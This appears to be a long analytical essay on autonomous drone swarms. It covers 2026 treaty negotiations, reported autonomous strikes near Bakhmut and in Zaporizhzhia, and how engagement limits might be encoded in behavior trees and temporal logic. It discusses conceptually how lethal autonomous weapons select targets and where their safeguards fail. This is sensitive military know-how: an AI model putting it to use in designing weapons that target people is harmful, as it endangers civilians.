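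In August, the ICRC (2026) wrote that the elements proposed in a later draft captured much of the substance of the discussions, but that a binding instrument would need several critical additions. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair had secured agreement on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted report heavily watered down, so the ICRC's praise for the August draft may not apply to the final version.

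Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, finds a gap in the adopted report. The report covers human control before and during deployment, but once an enemy jams a drone, only what people did before launch counts for liability. The operators never saw the target, and it would be hard to prove in court that they intended a particular death. He wants enforceable duties on states and liability for the companies that build the systems.

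Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to give the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. Løvold reports that on the last night delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and within about an hour and a half the text no longer included "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions".

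On November 21, 2026, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which the expert group will work on in 2027 and 2028. The states put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until it is drafted. The Swiss president of the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The agreement leaves open whether limits set before launch are enough, and any single state can block an answer under the consensus rule.

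### Two attacks without a link

Soldiers have reportedly already used drones that selected targets without a connection to an operator. The evidence for the two best-known cases differs in kind and quality.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, quotes him as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes a one-off mission with ten drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and its disclosure to June 10, 2026. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Officials have said that humans make the final decision, and Ukraine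 bans fully autonomous final targeting of people.

The drones sent back no video. The company later flew piloted drones over the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Nobody watched the attack, so the link between the drones and the deaths is an inference. The whole account also depends on the word of a man in the drone business.

The Zaporizhzhia case has more witnesses and some physical evidence, though nearly all of it comes from one side of the war. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a filling station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation. Operators had sent the drone to a particular station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognize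 propane tanks, chose the final target. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

As evidence, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian experts and officials said the drone flew in a group of about six, that none of the six transmitted radio signals, and that they had cameras but no antennas for an operator. The drones carried small Nvidia computers. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the experts could view its terrain images and the code listing its target types. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

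The ICRC's conditions separate the two attacks from each other and from the invented order:

| Condition | Invented order | Near Bakhmut | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Yes: armored vehicles | No: anything found | No: propane tanks |
| Limited area | 12 square kilometers | Yes, size not reported | One filling station |
| Limited duration | 40 minutes | Not reported | Not reported |
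| No civilians present | No: a hospital | Not reported | No |
| Supervision and a way to stop | None in the order | None | None, according to Ukrainian experts |

The Bakhmut test is a problem for anyone who defines control as influence on the outcome. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the people who launched the drones wanted everything in the area dead and largely got it, so by that definition they had considerable control. Yet the ICRC regards it as an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and the people who launched the drones could not have known whether a medic or a surrendering soldier was in the area. Supporters of written limits can fairly answer that they would never have approved such an order, since it had a boundary but no limit on target type. Their position therefore needs a standard for what the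 limits must contain.

It also weakens the argument that written limits make a mission easier to audit. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. If a swarm transmits nothing and destroys itself on impact, no one can check whether it stayed within its limits unless a record of the flight survives. In Zaporizhzhia, the enemy recovered the drone's instructions.

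Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the Zaporizhzhia operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is true, but they also chose to attack a station where civilians buy fuel, so the case is weak evidence that a person must approve each strike. A gun crew that shelled the station would not have selected a victim either, and might have killed more people. A supervisor with a video link might have steered the drone around the building, but in order to hit the propane tanks instead.

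A rule allowing autonomous weapons to attack only military objects away from civilians would have forbidden the mission before takeoff. The operators set limits on the place and type of target, but these did not cover where the drone would come down if it failed. To protect the people nearby, a commander would have needed a buffer around the route and a way to disarm the warhead when the drone went off course.

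### The facts that would decide between the views

No experiment can settle whether killing by profile violates human dignity. The other disagreements depend on facts that researchers can investigate:

1. Can programmers express the limits that matter, including conditions such as "do not strike near civilians", in a form that software can check?
2. Do commanders and lawyers correctly understand what a written limit allows?
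3. Do the drones obey? An enemy may jam or spoof their navigation, and learned software may act in ways that its developers never saw in testing.
4. If every drone keeps to its own limits, does the swarm as a whole keep to the commander's?
5. How quickly do the facts behind the limits change after launch, and can a supervisor notice in time to stop a strike? The ICRC's case for supervision is strongest where changes are frequent and the link survives.
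6. At the pace of a real attack, does a person who approves each strike refuse more of the wrong ones than good limits would block? If not, the practical case for individual approval fails, and only the argument from dignity remains.

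## Behavior trees and tactic libraries

A programmer turning the order for the twelve drones into software has to decide what each limit means and when each drone checks it. Robotics programmers often use a behavior tree for this. Video game developers invented behavior trees to control non-player characters. Roboticists adopted them because they are modular and flexible, according to *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026), which compares four ways to write robot missions.

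### How a behavior tree runs

A behavior tree runs in short cycles called ticks, often many per second. On each tick, the software starts at the top of the tree and works down through the branches. Every node it visits returns success, failure or running (started but not yet finished).

The nodes at the ends of the branches are called leaves. A condition leaf checks a fact, such as whether the battery is low, and returns success or failure. An action leaf makes the drone do something, such as fly to a waypoint, and may return running for hundreds of ticks before it succeeds or fails.

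The nodes higher up determine which leaves run. A sequence runs its children in order and stops at the first one that fails, so the last child runs only if all the others have succeeded. A fallback also runs its children in order but stops at the first one that succeeds, so the later children are alternatives. Both also stop at a child that is still running (Ingrand, 2025, *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*). *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (2025) describes a typical use, in which a drone flies to its waypoints while condition leaves check its battery, and the tree switches to the branch that flies it home when the battery runs low.

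### Where to put the no-strike check

Each of the twelve drones could run the following tree, in which each node's children run from top to bottom. The tree omits the limits on where the drone itself may fly.

```
Fallback
|-- Sequence: end of mission
|   |-- Condition: is it 14:40 or later?
|   |-- Action: fly home
|-- Sequence: strike
|   |-- Condition: is there an armored vehicle?
|   |-- Condition: is it inside the box?
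|   |-- Condition: is it at least 500 m from the hospital?
|   |-- Condition: has the swarm made fewer than four strikes?
|   |-- Action: release weapon
|-- Action: search
```

Suppose a drone detects a tank 700 meters from the center of the hospital at 14:10, after the swarm has made two strikes. The end-of-mission branch fails because it is too early, so the fallback tries the strike branch. All four conditions succeed and the drone releases its weapon. If the tank were 400 meters from the hospital, the third condition would fail, the sequence would stop before the release, and the drone would go back to searching.

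Suppose a programmer moves the hospital check to the search branch, so that the drones don't look for vehicles near the hospital. Someone comparing the tree with the order line by line would still find every limit. But a drone searching outside the circle can still see a tank inside it. On the next tick, the strike branch comes before the search branch, all its remaining conditions succeed, and the drone releases its weapon. The fallback then stops without reaching the hospital check.

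A drone can also skip a check that is in the right branch. Some sequences start again from their first child on every tick, while those with memory resume at the child that was still running. Suppose the strike branch includes a one-minute approach before the release. In a sequence with memory, the drone checks the target's distance from the hospital only once, before the approach. A tank driving toward the hospital at 10 meters per second could be 900 meters away at the check and 300 meters away at the release.

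A node's name does not reliably show its type. According to *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a plain "sequence" in the software library PyTrees works like a "reactive sequence" in another library, BehaviorTree.CPP. A lawyer could therefore approve a diagram that complies with the hospital limit in one library but violates it in the other.

### What a proof about a tree covers

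These mistakes are easy to overlook, but a model checker can find them. This program works through every state a tree can reach and either confirms that a rule always holds or returns a counterexample. For the twelve drones, the rule would be that the release never runs unless the hospital check has succeeded on the same tick. Both the misplaced check and the sequence with memory would break this rule.

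Ingrand checked a behavior tree for a drone that surveys an area. The tree had about 49 million reachable states, which took 76 minutes to compute on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. He then proved, among other things, that the drone tries to land when its battery is critical and that its flight level in the tree never exceeds three, or 6 meters at 2 meters per level. The second result resembles a geofence, but it limits only a number in the tree, and the drone could still climb higher if its altimeter were wrong.

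Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt Ingrand's tree in their own tool, BehaVerify, and found a fault. When the battery is low, the drone heads for its charging station. If the battery becomes critical on the way, the drone should land, but a node with memory resumes the flight and skips the battery checks. This is the same kind of mistake as checking the hospital distance only before the approach. Serbinowska and colleagues attribute the fault to the tree itself, although their version differs from the original because the two tools treat some nodes differently. Ingrand's proof did not reveal the fault because his rule did not require the drone to check the battery.

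Checking a height limit took 87 seconds on the tree with memory nodes and half a second on a version without them. Programmers who write engagement limits therefore have two reasons to avoid memory nodes: without them, the drone rechecks its conditions, and the tree is easier to verify.

Proofs about a tree's structure do not cover the code in its leaves. Unless a programmer supplies more information, Ingrand's model checker assumes that a leaf may return any of its possible signals. It can prove that the drone holds its fire when the hospital check fails, but not that the check fails when it should. The leaf could contain the wrong coordinates, or measure the distance from the drone instead of from the target, and the proof would still succeed. The leaf that detects armored vehicles is a bigger problem because, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, misidentified targets cause most collateral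 damage incidents.

Serbinowska and colleagues show that a proof can sometimes cover a leaf that contains a neural network. They trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid, one with 100 percent accuracy on its training data and the other with 99.95 percent. BehaVerify proved that neither network would steer the drone into an obstacle, but also that with the less accurate one, the drone could stop and never reach its goal.

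This was possible because each network had only 10,000 possible inputs, so the tool tried them all. Nobody can do the same for a camera, because even a 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible versions. BehaVerify has other modes for larger inputs, but the experiments did not use them. For now, proofs of this kind suit the limits on place, time and number of strikes much better than the limit on target type.

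The proofs also assume that nothing outside the tree changes during a tick. That is reasonable when ticks are short, but it does not cover the seconds between release and impact. A proof about one drone also does not extend to a group of twelve, and Ingrand expects that several trees running together would usually have too many states to check. Twelve copies of his survey tree could have more than 10⁹² combined states.

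Programmers can also generate a tree from rules instead of checking a finished one. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses rules written in temporal logic. For drones in underground mines, *Deployment of an Aerial Multi-agent System for Automated Task Execution* (2025) works backward from the goal, adding the actions that would achieve it and the conditions each action needs. Generating the tree should prevent many misplaced checks, but somebody still has to state the limits. If nobody lists the distance from the hospital as a condition for release, the generated tree will not contain it.

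### Libraries of tactics

Writing a new tree for every mission would be slow, so some developers store tested group maneuvers in a tactic library for an operator to pick and combine. *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018), a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, organizes such a library in layers. A mission consists of phases, such as the flight out, the time on station and the flight back. Each phase uses tactics, tactics consist of plays, and plays use algorithms.

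Giles applied this architecture to a contest between two swarms, a search for smugglers at sea and a disaster relief mission. Its 16 tactics include searching efficiently, tracking an object and relaying communications, and planners can reuse them across missions. But testing each tactic separately is not enough. Giles modeled the contest between swarms and generated possible sequences of events, one of which contained potentially undesired behavior.

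DARPA's OFFSET program used a similar hierarchy. In *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, program manager Chung (2021) compares the mission to a game and the tactics to plays. Below the tactics are the behaviors of individual robots and the algorithms, or skills, that those behaviors need. For example, an operator who calls for an "overhead scan" chooses the altitude, search grid spacing and number of drones, and the software works out where each drone flies.

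Chung lists dozens of tactics for the program's two systems, covering moving, scanning, patrolling, surrounding buildings and landing. None limits engagement. It is questionable whether a limit should be a tactic at all, because operators call a tactic when they need it, while a no-strike zone has to hold whatever the swarm is doing. If every armed tactic had its own copy of the no-strike check, a developer could forget to include it in a new tactic. It would be safer to attach the check to weapon release, so that every tactic has to pass through it.

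### Who writes the tactics

Northrop Grumman built RISE, one of the two OFFSET systems. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues, 2023) describes how RISE separates tactics from robotics. A tactic developer writes a Python program that assigns robots ready-made behaviors such as "move to". The developer needs to know how to program but not how a drone navigates or avoids a wall.

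Operators draw a symbol on a map to call up a tactic, sketch the area or route it applies to, and fill in a few values, all without writing code. They can link tactics so that one starts only after another has succeeded, and add timers or the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". The resulting plan looks a little like a behavior tree, since success and failure pass from one part to the next. The robots ran state machines, an older way of programming behavior, although Taranta and colleagues note that the field has been moving toward behavior trees.

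With this arrangement, developing a tactic took hours instead of weeks. During the last field experiment, the team decided that drones with low batteries should land near a recovery point. Developers changed the landing tactic and validated it in simulation within two hours, and more than seventy aircraft used it the same day. That speed is useful for a landing procedure but would be worrying for an armed tactic, because lawyers and testers would have very little time to notice a missing check.

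RISE also lets operators sketch no-go zones, which resemble geofences. The path planner routes around them as it would around a building. However, a drone that receives the planned path "may optionally follow" it, using its own local planner to avoid obstacles and other aircraft. For the individual drone, a no-go zone is therefore closer to a soft constraint than a hard one. This was probably adequate in the trials, where the zones were meant to keep the robots away from trees, walls and power lines, but a no-strike zone would need a stronger guarantee.

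### What the OFFSET trials tested

The team tested RISE in five outdoor field experiments. For the last one, in November 2021, they brought 274 air and ground vehicles to a mock town at Fort Campbell, on a site about 300 meters across with around 45 buildings. By the end of the two-week event, one operator was commanding 174 of them at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The program required a network that could support 250 vehicles, but no official experiment ran that many together, which Taranta and colleagues attribute to logistics.

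The operator worked with a commander who set the objectives, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, and an operations officer who led eight or nine people responsible for deploying the machines and for safety. The operator could also order all the aircraft to land and disarm over a separate emergency channel, which gave the swarm the kind of off switch the ICRC wants for autonomous weapons.

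The core team consisted entirely of RISE experts, so the trial does not show that a soldier without robotics training could do the operator's job. Taranta and colleagues leave a full user study for later. But a large swarm can need few commands. In one plan, nine tactics and 14 sketched areas, routes and points were enough to send out every available vehicle.

The trial tested maneuver and reconnaissance, not engagement limits. The robots carried Bluetooth transmitters in place of weapons and other payloads. Printed markers, similar to QR codes, represented bombs, medics and hostile people. A robot that came close enough could read from the inner part of a marker whether the object was hostile, friendly or harmless, so the trial did not test whether software can tell a combatant from a civilian.

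In a run with 100 robots, the swarm detected about 600 of these markers in the first 20 minutes. The team tried to engage hostile targets and enter buildings, but navigation and sensor errors often prevented this, so the robots mostly gathered information. Taranta and colleagues report no test of whether the swarm would hold fire at a boundary or stop after a set number of strikes.

### Golden Horde: bombs with preloaded rules

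In its Golden Horde program, the US Air Force tested weapons that carried rules of engagement. On December 15, 2020, an F-16 released two small guided bombs that could communicate and choose targets together. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), a mission planner had loaded the rules as a set of constraints. The bombs also had a list of approved "plays", group behaviors they could switch on or off when certain conditions were met.

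The bombs made contact with each other and detected a satellite navigation jammer. Using the rules, their software identified the two most important targets, which did not include the jammer. But someone had loaded the weapon software incorrectly, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system, and both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

The failure occurred between deciding and acting. A model checker could have proved that the bombs always choose a permitted target, and they would still have landed somewhere else. But the fail-safe location was also a limit that people set before launch, and it worked. Supporters of written limits can fairly cite it as a good design, provided that planners choose a location where nobody will be hurt.

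The team corrected the software and tried again on February 19, 2021, with four bombs. According to AFRL (2021), this time the bombs identified a target that appeared during the test, followed their rules, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. The final test, on May 25, used six bombs from two aircraft and met all three of its objectives (AFRL, 2021).

The published results do not establish the claim in Janes (2021), a defense publication, that the system "cannot violate" its rules of engagement. In the first test, the only effect of the rules that AFRL describes is that they ranked the jammer below two other targets. A ranking determines what the bombs attack first, but a no-strike zone has to prevent an attack even on the best target available. AFRL does not describe a case in which the rules forbade a target that the bombs would otherwise have attacked.

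AFRL also called the bombs semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules and use only approved plays. By that reasoning, loading the table of limits would make the twelve drones semi-autonomous, although they count as an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09.

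## Temporal logic and the engagement rules it can and cannot express

A behavior tree determines what a drone does next, but most of the order to the twelve drones concerns the whole flight, such as staying inside the box for 40 minutes. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for such rules. In *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation*, Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström (2013) based a mission language for teams of drones on a temporal logic. They wanted it to be readable and every construct to have an exact meaning, so that operators and engineers could not interpret the same mission differently.

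### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic relies mainly on three operators. "Always" (□) requires a condition to hold at every moment of a period, and "eventually" (◇) requires it to hold at least once. "Until" (U) requires one condition to hold without interruption until a second comes true, which must happen within the period. Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches a time interval to each operator and can compare measured quantities, such as distances. The older linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a series of steps.

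Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe a common pattern called reach-avoid:

(◇[0,T] Target) ∧ (□[0,T] Safe)

The drone must reach the target within T units of time and (∧) remain safe throughout.

"Until" is easy to misuse. A programmer might write "no release until a second drone confirms the target" as ¬release U[0,40] confirmed, where ¬ means "not". But the confirmation has to arrive within the interval under the standard definition of "until", which *A Signal Temporal Logic Approach for Task-Based Coordination of Multi-Aerial Systems* (Silano, Caballero et al., 2025) also uses. A drone that found no targets, and so never received a confirmation, would break the rule. The programmer should have written □[0,40] (release → confirmed), where the arrow means "if, then".

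### The order as formulas

In the STL version of the order, time runs in minutes from 14:00, and we assume that every drone is on the ground by 15:00. For drone i, p is its position and g is its target's position. The term "release" is true when the drone releases its weapon, and "armored" is true when its software classifies the target as an armored vehicle. The hospital's center is h, and n is the number of strikes the swarm has made.

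| Limit | Formula |
|---|---|
| Stay inside the box | □[0,40] (p in box) |
| Stay 500 m from the hospital | □[0,40] (distance(p, h) ≥ 500) |
| Strike nothing outside the box | □[0,60] (release → g in box) |
| Strike nothing near the hospital | □[0,60] (release → distance(g, h) ≥ 500) |
| Strike only armored vehicles | □[0,60] (release → armored) |
| Make no strikes after 14:40 | □[40,60] ¬release |
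| Make at most four strikes | □[0,60] (n ≤ 4) |

The first six rows apply to each drone separately and the last applies to the whole swarm, so the specification joins 73 formulas with "and". Searching the box requires the "eventually" operator, with the formula ◇[0,40] (some drone has the patch in view) for every patch of ground.

If a programmer used the interval [0,40] in every row and left out the rule against late strikes, no formula would apply after 14:40. A drone could then bomb the hospital at 14:41 without violating any formula.

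The last row is short only because it uses n, the swarm's shared count. Without a counter, even small numbers are awkward to express. For example, Sogokon and colleagues cite a rule that an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice before opening its doors there, which requires an unwieldy LTL formula.

### Robustness

A formula is either true or false for a given flight, but STL also measures how far the flight is from breaking it, a number called robustness. For a single comparison, robustness is the margin by which the comparison holds. A drone 530 meters from the hospital's center has a margin of 30 meters on the 500-meter rule, and one at 490 meters has a margin of −10 meters.

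The operators combine these margins. "Always" and "and" take the smallest, "eventually" and "or" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. Suppose a drone passes the hospital at distances of 900, 620, 530 and 700 meters. Its margins are 400, 120, 30 and 200 meters, so its robustness on this rule is the smallest of these, 30. If its closest distance to the edge of the box is 20 meters, its robustness on the two rules together is 20.

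In *Multi-Agent Temporal Logic Planning via Penalty Functions and Block-Coordinate Optimization*, Vlahakis, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2026) score a team the same way, by the smallest margin on any rule for any robot or group of robots. If one drone cuts 10 meters into the hospital circle, the mission scores −10 or lower, even if the other eleven follow every rule.

This is a sensible way to treat hard constraints, but the score mixes units. After three strikes, the rule n ≤ 4 has a margin of one strike. Since 1 is less than 20, the mission's score drops to 1, although no drone has moved closer to a boundary. The fourth strike, which the order allows, lowers the score to 0, which does not show whether a flight satisfies its formula. Writing the rule as n ≤ 4.5 would avoid the 0. "Armored" has no natural margin, so a programmer has to give it an arbitrary number.

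Silano and colleagues let users weight the rules by importance. In simulations of a wind turbine inspection, they gave more weight to avoiding obstacles and other drones than to the inspection, and the planner produced safer paths.

### From formulas to flight paths

One way to plan a mission is to search for the paths with the highest robustness. The planner describes each path as a series of waypoints joined by smooth curves, computes the score, and shifts the waypoints to raise it, within the aircraft's limits on speed and acceleration. The smallest margin changes abruptly when a different rule becomes the tightest, which makes this search difficult, so planners use a smooth approximation:

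min(a, b) ≈ −(1/λ) × ln(e^(−λa) + e^(−λb))

With margins of 30 and 45 meters and λ = 0.1, the approximation gives about 28 meters instead of the true minimum of 30. It never exceeds the true minimum, so it is conservative.

A search of this kind can get stuck on a bad plan that no small change improves. Mixed-integer programming avoids this by turning choices, such as whether to pass north or south of the hospital, into variables that are either 0 or 1. It finds a plan if one exists in its model, but Silano and colleagues note that it becomes intractable for longer missions.

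Another method uses software to translate the formula into an automaton, a machine whose states record which parts of the mission remain. The software also divides the map into cells and searches for a route that completes every part. The 4 by 3 kilometer box has 1,200 cells of 100 by 100 meters, so one drone has 1,200 possible positions, but twelve drones have about 9 × 10³⁶ possible arrangements.

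Any paths a planner returns with positive robustness satisfy the formula. If it returns none, the specification may be impossible to satisfy, or the search may have missed a solution.

The computation required rises quickly with the size of the group because every pair of drones needs a rule to keep them apart. Five drones form 10 pairs, twelve form 66, and the 250 machines DARPA envisioned for OFFSET would form 31,125. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which exact planning ran out of time with only five robots.

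Silano and colleagues needed 145 seconds to plan a 13-second inspection by three drones, and their search failed unless a simpler planner first supplied a rough solution. Three real drones flew the resulting plan around a virtual turbine and kept the required distances.

Faster methods provide weaker guarantees. Vlahakis and colleagues adjust the paths of one or a few robots at a time and penalize broken rules, increasing the penalty in stages. They prove that the search approaches a plan that small changes cannot improve, but that plan may still break a rule, so it needs a final check.

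Eappen and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates images, to produce paths, and they use robustness to steer those paths toward satisfying the formula. It plans in about a second, but it accepts only rectangular regions within the area its training covered. Replacing the hospital circle with a square around it would close 1 square kilometer instead of 0.8. The team also left obstacles out of its tests with large groups because its collision-avoidance controller can deadlock near obstacles.

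The engagement rules are poorly suited to planning, because nobody knows at 14:00 where the enemy vehicles will be. But a drone can check the rules when it is about to release a weapon, and according to Sogokon and colleagues, researchers originally developed STL for this kind of monitoring.

Monitoring takes less computation than planning, but rules about the whole group still require much more computation as it grows. In *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026), checking that messages can reach one member through a chain no longer than half the size of the group took an average of 17 milliseconds per time step with 30 members and 142 milliseconds with 50.

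### What two studies guarantee

A plan that satisfies a formula is not enough, because real aircraft stray from their planned paths. Pant, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Co-design of Control and Planning for Multi-rotor UAVs with Signal Temporal Logic*, addressed this in a simulation of two quadcopters. Each had to reach a goal region within 8 seconds and avoid a no-fly zone, and the two had to stay at least 0.2 meters apart:

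◇[0,8] (p in Goal) ∧ □[0,8] ¬(p in Unsafe), for each drone

□[0,8] (distance(p₁, p₂) ≥ 0.2), for the pair

They designed a flight controller and calculated that a drone using it could stray at most 1.75 meters from its path. Then they ran a planner that accepts only paths with a robustness above that figure, and it found a pair with a robustness of 1.88. Since this margin exceeds the largest possible error, the drones should satisfy the formula even when they stray. A mission with four drones, two on patrol and two making deliveries, had a robustness of 1.85.

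This guarantee is stronger than one about planned paths alone because it also covers the aircraft's motion. But the published figures do not fit the separation rule. The formula measures distance along the axis on which the drones are farthest apart, and by that measure they start 2 meters apart. Their margin is therefore at most 1.8 meters, not 1.88. The margin also has to allow for both drones' errors, and if each strayed 1.75 meters toward the other, they could collide.

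This may not matter in practice, because the errors in the simulations never came close to the worst case. But a formula can easily differ from its description. Pant and colleagues describe the rule as 0.2 meters of separation along every axis, while the formula requires it along only one.

In *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications*, Rastgoftar (2026) simulates 17 multicopters watching a square of 52 by 52 meters. Five hover in fixed positions, and each of the other twelve moves according to the positions of three neighbors. His specification, written in a version of LTL with time limits, combines seven requirements. Among other things, the moving drones must reach their positions before each phase of the mission ends, and the swarm must have seen the whole area by the end of the last phase.

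Rastgoftar proves that the drones converge on their positions, but one of his theorems assumes that they get close enough in time. The coverage target is 100 percent, and the designer chooses as many phases as the swarm needs to reach it. The paper reports no measured coverage. The specification contains no keep-out zone, minimum distance between drones or rule about weapons. The paper is a good example of how to write a search goal formally, but it provides no evidence about engagement limits.

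### What "armored" means

In the formula □[0,60] (release → armored), "armored" is true when the software reports that the vehicle is armored, whether or not it is. *Modelling and Verification of Multiple UAV Mission Using SMV* (Sirigineedi, Tsourdos and colleagues, 2010) uses a similar term in model-checking a group of drones that search a 2 by 2 kilometer area for targets and threats. One of its rules requires a drone to fly straight on if, among other conditions, there is no threat in the cell ahead. The drone detects threats only through its sensors, so it could obey the rule and still fly into a threat that the sensors missed.

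The size of this gap depends on the surroundings as well as the software. Suppose 20 armored vehicles and 180 civilian ones cross the box, and the classifier recognizes 95 percent of the armored vehicles but mistakes 2 percent of the civilian ones for armor. On average it will report 19 armored vehicles and 3.6 civilian ones as armor, so about 16 percent of its reports will be wrong. If the swarm makes its four strikes on vehicles picked at random from these reports, there is an even chance that at least one will hit a civilian vehicle, even though all four strikes satisfy the formula.

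Now suppose the enemy sends only two armored vehicles through the same traffic. On average, the classifier will report 1.9 of them and still mistake 3.6 civilian vehicles for armored ones, so about 65 percent of its reports will be wrong. The software, the formula and any proof about them have not changed.

Errors in position are easier to handle than errors in classification. If a target's reported position may be off by 50 meters, a programmer can set the minimum distance to 550 meters instead of 500. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is to require a higher confidence score before weapon release. This helps only as far as the classifier's scores are lower when it is wrong, which testers would have to establish in conditions like those of the mission.

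### Four rules of war

Even peacetime rules are hard to formalize when they were written for people. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt to check a drone's control system against the British Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. They formalized three short passages, such as the one requiring aircraft that meet head-on to turn right. They think that formalizing the whole document would be impractical and that some requirements, such as those that refer to a pilot's level of skill, cannot be formalized at present. The law of war has more requirements of that kind.

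Distinction is the easiest of the four main rules to write down, at least for objects. A commander can list types of vehicle that are military by nature, and the formula for target type applies the list. But a borrowed civilian truck is a lawful target only while soldiers use it. A programmer could add a term for "soldiers are using this truck", but a person or system would have to infer whether it is true from the behavior of people who may be trying to hide it.

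A programmer could encode a surrender rule as □(flag → □[0,10] ¬release), which stops a drone from firing for ten minutes after it detects a white flag. A vehicle's crew may also surrender by climbing out with their hands up or walking away, and each sign would need its own term. No list will be complete, because people trying to surrender to a drone will improvise. The ICRC points out that even a white flag is ambiguous. A formula can specify what a drone must do once a crew has surrendered, but recognizing surrender requires interpreting what people intend.

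Proportionality looks like an inequality:

□(release → harm ≤ k × advantage)

Software could estimate the harm roughly by counting the people it detects within the weapon's radius. The advantage is harder to quantify because it changes during the battle. Destroying a fourth tank may add little, unless that tank is about to reach an undefended bridge. There is also no agreed value for k, the rate of exchange between military advantage and civilian lives, and choosing one requires the moral judgment that the formula was supposed to replace. The lack of an agreed value was one of Sharkey's objections to Arkin's ethical governor.

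Individual precautions are easy to formalize, such as having a drone view a target from two directions, wait 30 seconds or use a smaller warhead. The legal duty to take all feasible precautions is harder to formalize, because what is feasible depends on fuel, enemy fire and the swarm's other tasks.

Precautions also involve comparing alternatives. Judging whether a drone chose the least harmful way to attack requires considering attacks it did not make, but LTL and STL assess one flight at a time. Sogokon and colleagues illustrate this problem with a robot that must take the shortest route. Its track shows whether it arrived, but not whether a shorter route existed. Researchers have developed logics that compare several possible runs, and a planner can also minimize harm without expressing that goal in the formula, but both approaches require someone to define harm first.

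### Replacing a judgment with a stricter rule

Defenders of formal limits can fairly reply that engineers can often avoid a difficult judgment by writing a stricter rule. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, did this for the "reasonable care" that the law expects of drivers. According to Sogokon and colleagues, the company proposed five rules, such as "Do not hit someone from behind", and gave them precise mathematical definitions.

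A swarm could follow a similar rule in place of proportionality:

□(release → clearance ≥ 200)

Here, clearance is the distance in meters from the target to the nearest person or vehicle that the software has not identified as military. Under this rule, the drone will not fire at a tank while it detects a crowded bus beside the tank, so nobody has to weigh one against the other.

The rule prevents some strikes, and how many depends on how many people live in the area. A circle with a 200-meter radius covers about 0.13 square kilometers. If groups of civilians are scattered at random, with an average of five per square kilometer, about 47 percent of the tanks will have at least one group inside the circle. With 20 per square kilometer, about 92 percent will. An enemy who learned the rule could prevent even more strikes by parking tanks beside houses, which would put more civilians in danger.

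Holding fire can also lead to deaths. If a tank is shelling a village from its main street, a strike that endangers a few residents may be lawful and save many others, but the rule forbids it.

The stricter rule also depends on detection, so it does not protect a family inside a house where the cameras cannot see them. A strict rule can also have the wrong aim. Critics of Mobileye's rules object that they focus on keeping the car from causing an accident rather than on avoiding accidents altogether. A clearance rule could similarly protect a commander from blame without protecting the people nearby.

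Even so, the reply is convincing for missions over open country, where a wide clearance rules out few strikes. In a town, the same clearance would ground the swarm almost completely, which would be acceptable to the ICRC but not to a commander who needs to fight there.

Researchers could measure how often a fixed clearance rule disagrees with military lawyers by asking the lawyers to judge a large set of recorded scenes. For clearances of 100, 200 and 500 meters, they would count the strikes that the lawyers reject but the rule permits, and those that the lawyers accept but the rule blocks. A commander could then choose a clearance knowing how common each kind of disagreement is. The choice is still a judgment about how much risk to civilians is acceptable, but the commander makes it once, before launch, for every target the swarm might find.

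## Can commanders write and read formal limits correctly?

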